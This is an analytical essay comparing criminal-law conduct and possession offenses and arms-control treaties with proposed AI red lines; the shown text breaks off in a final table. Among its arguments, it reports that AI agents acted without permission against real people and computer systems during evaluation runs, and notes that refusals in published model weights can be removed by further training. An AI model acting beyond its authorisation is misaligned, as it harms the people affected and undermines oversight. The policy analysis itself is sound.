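# Conduct-based and possession-based prohibitions in law as analogies for AI red lines

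## AI red lines and the two ways a law can draw a prohibition

An AI red line is a limit on an AI system's capabilities, behavior or use that developers, users and the system itself must never cross. Anyone who drafts one has to decide whether to forbid a system from being able to do something dangerous or from doing it. In criminal law, fraud, assault and breaking into computers are crimes because of what the offender did, while keeping a nerve agent at home is a crime even if the owner never uses it. Legislatures have long used both kinds of prohibition and have seen where each goes wrong, so people writing rules for AI have reason to study them.

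Two civil society organizations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Its signatories, now more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations, urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign does not endorse particular red lines and leaves their wording to scientists and diplomats. In late November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

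### Capability, propensity and behavior

A locksmith can open her neighbor's front door. That is a capability, and she has it whether or not she ever uses it. Her propensity, or disposition, is how likely she is to open the door when the neighbor is away and nobody is watching. For nearly all locksmiths, that likelihood is close to zero. If she does let herself in, that is behavior. Someone can also have a strong propensity without the capability, as her brother would if he badly wanted to get inside but didn't know how to pick a lock.

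AI researchers draw the same distinction. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, describe capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. In the standard model of a capability, the chance of success at a task rises steadily with ability: $P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the transition and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A propensity such as caution needs a different model, because either too much or too little of it can cause failure. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only while the propensity lies between a lower and an upper limit. They prompted six families of language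 models toward one extreme or the other, and predicted the models' performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

So a regulator who knows only what a model can do lacks some of the information that would help to forecast what it will do. But this result shouldn't carry too much weight, because none of the four propensities in that experiment (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge) is close to a willingness to break into computers. The later battery of 28 propensities has no such item either.

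A model crosses a capability line once it can do a specified dangerous thing, whether or not it does it. It crosses a behavioral line when it does the thing or tends to do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. Capability lines are hard to test for because tests record only performance, and a model can fail a test despite having the competence. To make this less likely, evaluators use elicitation, which means trying to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools or further training.

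The campaign's own documents blur the distinction between behavior and capability. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes AI behaviors as "what the AI systems can do", which is a definition of capability, and its examples of behavioral lines include a ban on developing systems *capable* of replicating themselves without authorization. A companion article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, calls in one example for systems that are "unable" to conduct public surveillance and in the next for systems that refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. A model that reliably refuses such requests might fully satisfy a behavioral line while far exceeding the capability line for the same hazard.

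Companies and campaigners have largely defined thresholds in qualitative or capability-based terms, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). By contrast, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that government prohibitions in those jurisdictions address what somebody does with a system almost four times as often as what the system can do.

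### Uses, behaviors and what makes a good line

In 2025 members of a World Economic Forum council on the future of AI, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, published *AI red lines*, a short analysis of how to draw such limits. It divides them into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviors. Limits on use constrain people, as when the EU's AI Act restricts how they may employ AI-based video surveillance. Limits on behavior apply to the system itself, whatever its user wants. For example, an AI agent must not spy through webcams even when doing so would help with a legitimate request.

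Drafters can often address the same hazard with either a ban on use or a ban on behavior. For impersonation, a ban on use would forbid a person to direct an AI system to pose as someone else, while a ban on behavior would require that the system never claim to be human, even under instruction. The council expects enforcement to differ too. Bans on use would typically carry penalties after a violation, as other rules on human conduct do, while bans on behavior might combine such penalties with requirements for developers to meet before release, such as certification.

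Neither of the council's categories is a capability line. Both concern something that happens, and a capability can exist for years with nothing happening.

The council wants a red line to have three properties. Clarity means the forbidden behavior is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means a violation does severe harm and clearly violates social norms. Universality means the line holds across contexts, places and times. The council then lists nine candidates: self-replication, breaking into computer systems, advising on weapons of mass destruction, physical attacks on humans, impersonating a human, defamation, unauthorized surveillance, disclosing private information, and discrimination.

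The council itself says that several of these fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction fails on clarity, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. Defamation has gray areas, and countries define it differently. Discrimination fails on universality, because legally protected categories vary by jurisdiction.

One participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it moves from the abstract danger that prompted it. He was talking about red lines on AI systems that improve themselves, where the danger is hard to state. The objection seems weaker for a red line on breaking into computers, because the act that a drafter can describe is close to the harm that people fear. The council raises no doubt about that candidate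 red line.

### The parts of a crime

Criminal lawyers break an offense into elements. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote as a model for US states, recognizes three kinds of outward element: conduct, attendant circumstances and results (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Introduction to Element Analysis & Interpreting Statutes*). If someone enters a hospital's computer network without permission and wrecks its files, the entry is the conduct, the lack of permission is an attendant circumstance and the wrecked files are the result.

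The *Model Penal Code* also requires a mental element, which lawyers call *mens rea*. As a rule, a person is guilty only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, as the particular offense requires. The act and the state of mind must also coincide, as Lumen Learning's *Criminal Elements* explains, and where an offense requires a bad result, the prosecutor must also prove that the harm occurred and that the act caused it.

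Many offenses require no result, and some require no special circumstances either. The prosecution must prove every element of an offense beyond a reasonable doubt, a rule that the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* placed at the start of its draft. When a legislature leaves out an element, the prosecution therefore has less to prove and the accused has less protection.

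A conduct offense is a crime defined by an act, such as fraud or unauthorized access, while a possession offense is defined by knowingly holding or controlling a forbidden thing. The forbidden things are usually "dangerous means", which are weapons, materials, tools or information that someone could use to do harm. Possession seems more like a state of affairs than an act, but the *Model Penal Code* counts it as an act if the possessor knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have been able to get rid of it.

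### One hazard, six prohibitions

Suppose someone obtains a program that can break into a hospital's computers and lock its patient records. A legislature can intervene at six points. The wordings below are illustrations built from the elements above and are not taken from any country's statutes.

| Where the law steps in | The ban | What a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | No one may damage a hospital's records by entering its computers without permission. | The entry, the lack of permission, the damage, that the entry caused it, and a state of mind such as recklessness about the damage |
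| Act done | No one may knowingly enter a hospital's computers without permission. | The entry, the lack of permission, and that the defendant knew of both |
| Attempt | No one may try to enter a hospital's computers without permission. | The intent to get in, and conduct that went far enough toward doing so |
| Endangerment | No one may recklessly release an intrusion program and so put a hospital's patients in danger. | The release, a real danger to patients, and the defendant's awareness of the risk |
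| Tool held with intent | No one may hold an intrusion program intending to use it to enter a hospital's computers without permission. | Knowing control of the program, and the intent |
| Tool held at all | No one may hold a program able to break into a hospital's computers. | That the program has this ability, and the defendant's knowing control of it |

Attempt, like conspiracy, is an inchoate offense, a crime committed on the way to another crime. Endangerment offenses punish the creation of risk, even if the defendant never wanted an intrusion. The table uses concrete endangerment, which requires that somebody was actually in danger. A legislature that chose abstract endangerment would ban the release of intrusion programs because such releases are generally dangerous, and the prosecutor would not have to show that this release threatened any patient.

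If a hospital pays a security tester to attack its own network, her permission defeats a charge of unauthorized entry. It also defeats charges of attempt and possession with intent, because she never meant to enter without permission. But under a ban on possession alone, she is guilty as soon as she downloads her tools. A legislature might accept that result where a single successful attack would do irreparable harm, but it has less strict options. It can adopt a purpose test, which makes a thing unlawful because of what someone made, adapted or held it for, rather than what it is. Or it can impose a safe-keeping duty, which allows possession on condition that the holder secures, registers or licenses the thing.

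The council's red line against breaking into computer systems corresponds to the ban on the act, except that an AI system breaks in instead of a person. A red line on capability is closest to the ban on possessing the tool, because the developer would cross it by having a model that is able to break in. A prosecutor would have to prove that the model has this ability, which could lead to a long argument about elicitation, the methods used to draw out what a model can do.

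### What the comparison can settle

Comparing AI rules with weapons law or computer-crime law shows why legislatures chose one form of ban or another, and what failures followed, such as a statute that covers honest security testers. Someone drafting an AI rule can then check whether the same reason holds and whether the same failure is likely. The comparison can't show what the AI rule should be. A ban on private stocks of nerve agent rests on the facts that hardly anyone has a good use for it and that a chemist can identify a sample. Neither is true of a general-purpose model that is good at finding software flaws, since a hospital's security staff can use it to defend their systems and nobody can determine its abilities by inspecting the file.

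The main disanalogy is that a model is both an object that someone holds and a system that acts. A jar of nerve agent does nothing until somebody opens it. A developer holds a model much as someone holds that jar, since the model is a set of files that the developer can copy, lock up or delete. But a model running as an agent, with tools and a network connection, also takes individual steps that no person chose. The historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* because he considers AI the first technology that can make decisions by itself.

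Schwab and colleagues cite 2026 reports from the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers about agents that acted without permission against real people and computer systems during tests of their abilities. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. An inspector who weighs a jar to check for illegal possession runs no comparable risk of causing the offense.

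Criminal codes do not readily treat an AI model as an offender. The *Model Penal Code* defines an act as a bodily movement, and its definition of a person covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. A model has no body and fits none of these categories. Under those definitions, only a developer or a user could commit any of the six offenses, and a court could apply a rule about a model's behavior only if the rule placed a duty on someone other than the model.

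A red line on capabilities also looks different depending on whether the model is treated as something a developer possesses or as an actor. For the developer, the line resembles a familiar possession offense. If it applies to the model as an actor, it resembles a law against knowing how to pick locks, and criminal law does not generally punish people for their abilities. How much of the law of possession carries over depends on which description fits, and that probably differs between a model in storage and the same model operating on a live network.

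## Why legislatures ban dangerous means instead of waiting for harmful acts

A ban on possession applies to people who have hurt nobody, so a legislature needs a reason to prefer it to punishing harm when it occurs. Much of the standard reasoning comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His working paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published the next year, compares controlling accidents by letting victims sue afterwards with controlling them by setting safety rules beforehand. Shavell argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anybody would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

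*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) widened the comparison to include criminal law and court injunctions. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) then described three ways the state can time its intervention: prevent an act, punish the act whether or not harm follows, or respond only after harm occurs. A possession offense combines prevention with punishment, since the state punishes someone for having a gun in order to prevent a shooting.

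Legislatures also ban dangerous means because some harm is irreversible and because a few suppliers sometimes control the means. Both reasons matter a good deal for AI, though they play little part in Shavell's analysis.

### Harm that nobody can undo or pay for

Punishing a harmful act mostly serves to deter later ones. That is tolerable for car theft, where the victim may get the car back and there will be many later thieves to deter. If a single misuse could kill thousands of people, a legislature needs to act before the first case.

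In AI, the irreversible step often comes well before any harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall the copies people download, but it can withdraw a model the same day if it has kept the weights on its own servers. So irreversibility is a better argument for strict rules on publishing a dangerous model than for strict rules on having one.

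Liability gives a firm too little financial reason to prevent harm that it couldn't pay for. Suppose a firm's activity has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, for an expected loss of $10 million. If the firm is worth only $100 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100,000. It has no financial reason to spend more than $100,000 on preventing the accident, even though precautions costing up to $10 million would be worthwhile for society. Insurance doesn't fully solve this, because part of the premium would cover losses that the firm would never have to bear.

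A fine for a risky act can be much smaller than the bill for the harm it might cause. Let $p$ be the chance of harm, $H$ its size and $A$ the firm's assets. If the firm is liable only after harm occurs, its expected cost is $p \times \min(H, A)$. If inspectors catch the act with probability $q$ and impose a fine $F$, the expected cost is $q \times \min(F, A)$. Suppose the expected loss $pH$ is $10 million and the firm has $100 million in assets. If inspectors catch every violation, a $10 million fine makes the firm bear the whole expected loss. If they catch one in ten, the fine has to be $100 million, which is everything the firm owns, and if they catch fewer, the firm doesn't have enough assets for any fine to make it bear the whole expected loss.

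In Shavell's example, an actor gains 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the state penalizes him only when harm occurs, it deters him only if he has assets of at least 500. A fine of 100 that is certain to follow the act itself deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

Fines don't deter people who have nothing to lose or who expect to escape, so Shavell favors physical prevention or criminal punishment in those cases. He uses this reasoning to explain why attempting a crime and carrying certain concealed weapons are crimes. These acts are very harmful on average, and people who commit serious crimes often have few assets and are hard to catch. By the same reasoning, someone carrying a concealed pocket knife might well face no sanction because the expected harm is too small.

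How well this reasoning applies to AI depends on whom the rule is meant to deter. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for $10 billion of harm, so the calculation above gives no reason to regulate it in advance. That changes if the harm is larger than even that company could pay for, or if victims can't trace the harm to the model and so never sue. Liability is weakest as a deterrent for a small start-up that publishes a powerful model, and for an anonymous user who wants to cause mass death and doesn't expect to survive. Threatening such a user with prison probably achieves very little, so the authorities' remaining option is to control what he can obtain.

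Liability can also deter too much. Schwartzstein and Shleifer model courts and regulators that both make mistakes about whether a firm should have taken precautions. They find that replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient when the activity's benefits to society exceed the harm that careless firms might do. For AI, this supports safety standards that protect compliant developers from some suits, but it doesn't support banning models.

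### When the thing is easier to find than the act

Someone who pollutes a reservoir at night is hard to catch, and Shavell points out that a fence may cost much less than posting police around the water. Similarly, an inspector can check in one visit whether a hotel has sprinklers, while checking whether its staff always use the barbecue safely would take continuous monitoring. Possession offenses also simplify enforcement, because an officer who finds a nerve agent in a garage doesn't have to discover what the owner was planning.

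A drawback of intervening early is that the state has far more cases to deal with, because dangerous behavior usually hurts no one. Shavell guesses that if courts had to judge all the behavior that could lead to ordinary accident claims, they would face at least a thousand times as many cases. In a simple model with offenders who are indifferent to risk, Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, find that punishing acts deters as well as punishing harm but means punishing more people.

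A trained model is a poor fit for a possession ban because an inspector can't read its abilities from its files, and a thief can carry those files away on a disk. A large data center is much easier to find, which is one reason proposals to control AI so often focus on computing power.

Misuse of an AI model is sometimes easier to detect than misuse of chemicals. When users reach a model through its developer's servers, the developer can log their requests and look for signs of misuse, but nobody else sees the requests a person makes to a downloaded copy at home. Ease of detection therefore favors rules about conduct for hosted models, and rules that take effect at training or publication, before copies spread, for downloadable ones.

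### The cost of taking a useful thing from harmless people

Shavell holds that the less the authorities know about how dangerous an act is, the longer they should wait. If they can't tell whether a person who carries a gun will threaten anyone with it, it may be better to punish only those who brandish their guns. This reasoning has little bearing on nerve agents, which almost nobody has a lawful reason to own. It is more relevant to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are used to make both cold remedies and methamphetamine. According to *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a study of Czech policy, these chemicals are cheap and available because drug companies use them widely and lawfully.

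A second invented example shows what a ban costs when most owners are harmless. A million people own a product, and each gains $50 from it. Ten of them would each use it to cause $20 million of harm, or $200 million in total. A ban takes away $50 million of benefit, so it must prevent more than 25% of the harm to leave society better off. If it prevents 40%, it saves $80 million, for a net gain of $30 million. If it prevents only 20%, it saves $40 million, for a net loss of $10 million.

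That break-even point depends on the benefit per owner, $50, and the expected harm per owner, $200 ($20 million divided by 100,000), not on the number of owners. The ban is worthwhile if it prevents more than a quarter of the harm (50/200). That may be difficult, because harmless owners are likely to hand the product in and the ten dangerous ones are likely to keep it. Whether a ban is fair to the harmless owners is a separate question.

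A milder rule can do better than a ban. Suppose a license costs each owner $5 in fees and trouble and prevents 20% of the harm. It saves $40 million and costs owners $5 million, for a net gain of $35 million. A ban that prevents twice as much harm has a net gain of $30 million.

General-purpose AI models change both sides of this calculation. They help people write, program and do research, so the benefit per user could be much more than $50. At $500 per user, a ban would cost $500 million, which is more than all the harm it could prevent. But if each misuse did $20 billion of damage instead of $20 million, the total would be $200 billion, and a ban that prevented just 1% of it would save $2 billion. Much of the disagreement about AI bans is about which of these changes is larger, and nobody has good figures for the worst misuses.

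### Few suppliers, and how long a shortage lasts

A ban on means works best when the authorities can cut off supply at a few points. Methamphetamine provides the clearest evidence. Only nine factories worldwide were making ephedrine and pseudoephedrine when the Portland *Oregonian* reported on the history of the 1990s trade, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. By the mid-1990s, Congress had removed a record-keeping exemption for distributors of certain ephedrine products and allowed the US Drug Enforcement Administration to cancel a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In May 1995, the agency shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the chemicals used to make the drug.

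Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used this shutdown as a natural experiment. After the supply fell, the drug's price tripled and its purity dropped from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony methamphetamine arrests halved, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

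The effects were mostly temporary. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months.

The supply shock affected the whole market, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison and relies on how suddenly everything changed. Other enforcement was also putting pressure on supply. Correctional News reports that American and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine bound for traffickers over eighteen months ending in 1995. The evidence that a sharp cut in precursors temporarily reduced drug use seems fairly strong, but the evidence on how much of the drop came from closing those two firms is weaker.

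Later controls had a different result. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that restricted over-the-counter cold medicines on different dates. The restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but the study found no evidence that consumption changed. Presumably users bought the drug from producers who didn't depend on local pharmacies.

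By 2022 the producers had largely changed ingredients. The DEA (2025) reports that 99.6% of the samples in its profiling program were made from P2P, a different precursor. The product hadn't become weaker, because producers had removed virtually all of the drug's unwanted form.

Substitution like this makes a ban much less valuable. In the invented example, a ban had to prevent 25% of the harm to break even. A ban that prevented 40% of the harm for eighteen months and none afterwards would average only 6% over ten years, and harmless owners would go without the product for all ten.

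Only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models, and they depend on a small number of chip makers, so governments know whom to regulate. But unlike ephedrine, a published or stolen model isn't consumed when used, and anyone who has it can make more copies at almost no cost. Other developers may also reach the same capability by another route. A capability limit that binds the leading companies might therefore delay the capability's spread by a year or two. That delay could be very useful if hospitals and software companies repair their systems in the meantime, and much less useful if they don't.

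### Concentration limits as a stand-in for danger

Many chemicals that bomb makers want have ordinary household uses, so the European Union's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors bans some of them only above a set concentration. For hydrogen peroxide, which people use as a bleach and disinfectant, the limit is 12% by weight. Members of the public may not acquire, possess or use a stronger solution, although a member state may license them to hold solutions of up to 35%. The ban does not apply to professional users. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

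The 12% concentration limit is a legal proxy, a measurable property that stands in for danger, which is hard to measure directly. Solutions don't suddenly become dangerous at 12%, and the limit catches some harmless buyers while missing anyone who finds another way to make a bomb. It still works tolerably well because stronger solutions are more dangerous, most households can manage with weaker ones, and a laboratory can settle any dispute cheaply.

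Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties but does not make the model illegal. As with peroxide, regulators can measure the quantity, and danger tends to rise with it.

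The other conditions hold less well for AI. A limit on peroxide concentration doesn't affect most household uses, but ordinary users often want the most capable AI model they can get. The danger of 12% peroxide also stays the same from year to year, whereas developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A fixed limit on computation therefore gradually allows models as capable as those it once blocked.

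### Conditions that favor each form of law

| Form of law | Conditions that favor it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | The injurer can pay, victims can identify him, and he knows more about the risk than the state does | An object falls from a crane and injures a passer-by |
| Ban on the act | Many wrongdoers couldn't pay for the harm, police can observe the act, and the means have many lawful uses | Brandishing a gun |
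| License or safe-keeping duty | The thing is dangerous in the wrong hands, but some people need it and officials can identify them | Strong hydrogen peroxide |
| Ban on possession | One misuse could do irreversible harm, threats won't deter the likely offender, misuse is hard to see but the thing is easy to find, and it has few lawful uses, few suppliers and no easy substitute | A nerve agent |

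A legislature can combine regulation before harm occurs with liability afterward. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. For example, a city can require restaurants to install sprinklers and rely on the threat of lawsuits to deter them from keeping oily rags in a storage closet.

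### Should the law regulate the model or its use?

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a 2025 essay by a lawyer who works on AI safety, argues for banning dangerous means. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people across most mental work. The essay criticizes proposals to ban AI that "could lead to human extinction". If the outcome defines the offense, nobody can prove a violation until it is too late, and extinction leaves no one to enforce the rule. The lawyer instead wants to ban precursor capabilities, such as autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale and systematic deception, with thresholds precise enough to impose liability without proof of intent.

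She objects that the EU's AI Act forbids companies to market or use certain systems but lets them build the same systems internally. This fairly describes the Act's list of prohibited practices. But she goes too far in saying that the prohibitions apply only once harm is measurable. Some of them, such as the ban on building facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, require no proof of harm.

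Her model is nuclear arms control, with figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. International inspectors use these figures to decide how much missing material they must be able to detect, not to limit possession. The figures show how useful a measurable quantity can be, but deception is harder to measure than plutonium. The essay warns that if AI experts don't define dangerous capabilities, policymakers will fall back on limits on computing power and companies will find ways around those limits.

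A reader who commented on the essay proposed banning the training of any model with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 training operations, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. He conceded that these limits might be too strict or too permissive. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% on that test in 2023, so the third limit would have banned a model that millions of people went on to use. Another commenter doubted that bright lines are the answer. He wrote that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some rules vague and sanctions companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith, and that this works because its officials are professional and publish guidance.

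Opponents would regulate how AI models are used, because the same model can draft a school lesson and a fraudulent email. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that whether an output is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, may look like any other business message and be harmful only because of the link a criminal attaches. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection when he vetoed a bill on the largest AI models in September 2024. He said the bill didn't account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

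For fraud, the case for punishing harmful acts instead of banning the means seems stronger. The means are widely available and have many lawful uses, and victims can often report what happened. Banning models that can write a convincing email would take a useful tool from nearly everyone and barely hinder a determined criminal.

Waiting to punish harmful use is harder to defend when a model can help with biological weapons. Punishment comes too late if the first use starts an epidemic, and the worst offenders may not fear it. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a developer could reserve that help for vetted researchers and leave the rest of the model open to everyone. This is closer to a license than to a ban on possession, and it is feasible while the model stays on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, users can remove the model's refusals with further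 training. To prevent this, the developer has to either keep the capability out of the model or not publish the weights.

Software intrusion falls between these cases. Defenders need much the same skills as attackers, so a ban on the capability would hinder defenders too, but a single flaw in widely used software can expose thousands of hospitals at once. Licensing looks more promising than either a ban or punishing only harmful acts, provided that vetted defenders can repair their systems before unvetted people get an equally capable model.

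## Weapons treaties: from banning use to banning possession

International law on poison and germ weapons began with bans on use, and states took more than eighty years to extend it fully to possession. The Hague Convention of 1907 condemned the use of poison in war, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". Neither treaty barred governments from developing or stockpiling such weapons. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, recounts how attempts to agree a complete ban at the League of Nations failed in the 1930s.

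Many states also joined the Protocol with reservations that kept their right to use the banned weapons against countries outside the Protocol, or against a party that broke it. Among those states, the ban on use had become a promise not to use the weapons first. A government that plans to retaliate needs weapons, so the reservations gave it a reason to keep a stockpile. Its neighbors couldn't tell whether the stockpile was for retaliation or attack.

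### The general purpose criterion

In the late 1960s, Britain and a few allies proposed dealing with biological weapons first and chemical weapons later. The United States helped by giving up its own biological weapons in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to abolish an entire category of weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It now has 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' overview, *Biological Weapons Convention*.

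Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention (reprinted by National Academies Press) forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows peaceful uses because vaccine makers and hospitals need dangerous microbes.

Botulinum toxin shows how it works. Doctors inject tiny doses to treat muscle spasms, and armies have studied the toxin as a weapon. The steps are:

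1. **Coverage.** The treaty has no list of banned substances. It covers every toxin, natural or synthetic, so botulinum toxin falls within it.
2. **Purpose.** Treating patients is a peaceful purpose. So is testing gas masks or detectors. Goldblat notes that the negotiators ruled out stocks for defense, retaliation or deterrence, which closed the gap that the Geneva reservations had left.
3. **Type.** The form must suit the purpose. A clinic needs a preparation for injection and would struggle to explain one designed for dispersal over a city.
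4. **Quantity.** A few vials fit a clinic's needs. A kilogram doesn't fit the needs of any clinic in the world.

Under the purpose test in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, whether a toxin is lawful depends on why it is held. The test also covers agents invented after 1972, including genetically engineered ones, which a fixed list of banned agents would have missed. American criminal law later applied the same test to individuals.

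Article I applies a different test to weapons and delivery equipment, based on whether they were designed for hostile use. The United States interpreted this as covering only items whose design shows that they could have no other use or that they were intended for the banned use. Goldblat observes that few items would meet that standard.

The criterion's weakness is that outsiders can't observe a party's purpose, and the parties never agreed how much of any agent a given purpose requires. The parties also don't have to declare what they hold. The treaty doesn't ban research either, probably because work on a vaccine and work on a weapon can look much the same.

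The convention doesn't expressly ban use. Iran proposed adding such a ban in 1996, but many states feared reopening the text. The usual argument is that the ban on possession already covers use, because nobody can use a weapon without possessing it. This reasoning doesn't carry over to AI, because someone who rents access to a model on a developer's servers uses it without ever holding it. Regulators who limit who may hold a model therefore need a separate rule for its users.

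### A ban without inspectors and a ban with them

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, but it also ran a very large secret germ weapons program. In the spring of 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States blamed a release from a military facility, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. No inspector had the right to visit the facility. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Russian authorities did not admit until 1992 that the country had broken the treaty.

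The lack of inspection also harmed states under suspicion, which, as Goldblat points out, had no impartial body that could clear them. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of involvement in spraying a toxic "yellow rain" over Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Some scientists later found that the yellow material was largely wild honeybee droppings, and several laboratories failed to confirm the early reports of toxins. AI developers who want to convince people that they keep a dangerous capability locked up have a similar problem if no outsider can check.

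The negotiators had accepted a germ weapons treaty without inspection because they thought such weapons were unpredictable and of little use in battle, so a cheater would gain little. They considered chemical weapons useful enough to make cheating tempting. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, therefore bans both use and possession and requires states to declare their stocks and factories. Its schedules sort chemicals by danger and by lawful use. Sarin is on Schedule 1, and a state may keep no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine and protection. Phosgene, which industry uses in huge amounts to make plastics, is on Schedule 3, which has much lighter rules.

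The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention guide inspections, but a general purpose criterion, based on intended use, defines the ban. Chlorine is on no schedule, and water companies buy it in bulk, yet it becomes a chemical weapon when an army puts it in a bomb.

According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, its inspectors stayed at destruction plants while the plants were running, watching through closed-circuit television and checking the records. By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 metric tonnes of chemical weapons. Eight states had declared these stocks, according to NACWC, India's authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

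This is much better than the record on germ weapons, but inspection is only part of the reason, because the states concerned had chosen to declare their stocks and pay for destroying them. Inspectors are better at confirming that a willing government has kept its promises than at finding what an unwilling one hides. In its report on the destruction of the last American stocks, *This is Beirut* noted that some states probably still have secret reserves. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

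### Landmines

Older rules on anti-personnel mines governed how armies used them. A 1980 protocol, strengthened in 1996, required armies to record their minefields and allowed some kinds of mine only inside marked and guarded areas. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years but may keep a small number to train people to clear mines.

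Rules on use work better for rifles than for mines, because a soldier decides when to fire a rifle, whereas a mine explodes when somebody steps on it, perhaps twenty years after a soldier lawfully laid it. An AI agent running unattended poses some of the same difficulty, since its operator may have done nothing wrong when launching it.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* groups the chemical, biological and landmine bans as precedents for AI red lines, on the grounds that each treats a risk as intolerable rather than something to manage. The treaties are less absolute than that, because they make exceptions for medicine, protection and training, and they let states withdraw. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice of withdrawal in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

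### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, sets different rules on possessing nuclear weapons for two categories of state. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs. All other parties agree not to acquire them and get access to civil nuclear power, which a speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes as compensation.

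A country without nuclear weapons may hold reactors and even enriched uranium, as long as the International Atomic Energy Agency can account for the material. Inspectors measure the material and compare it with the records. They need to catch any gap at least as large as the quantities mentioned earlier, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

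This kind of bookkeeping works for plutonium because plutonium doesn't multiply in storage. Goldblat says it is impractical for germs, and a laboratory can regrow a stock from one vial. The files that make up an AI model are closer to germs in this respect, while the chips used to train it are closer to plutonium.

### What inspectors could count in AI

| What a treaty might limit | Could inspectors count it? | What the count would miss |
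|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes in large data centers, with difficulty in small ones | What the owner runs on them |
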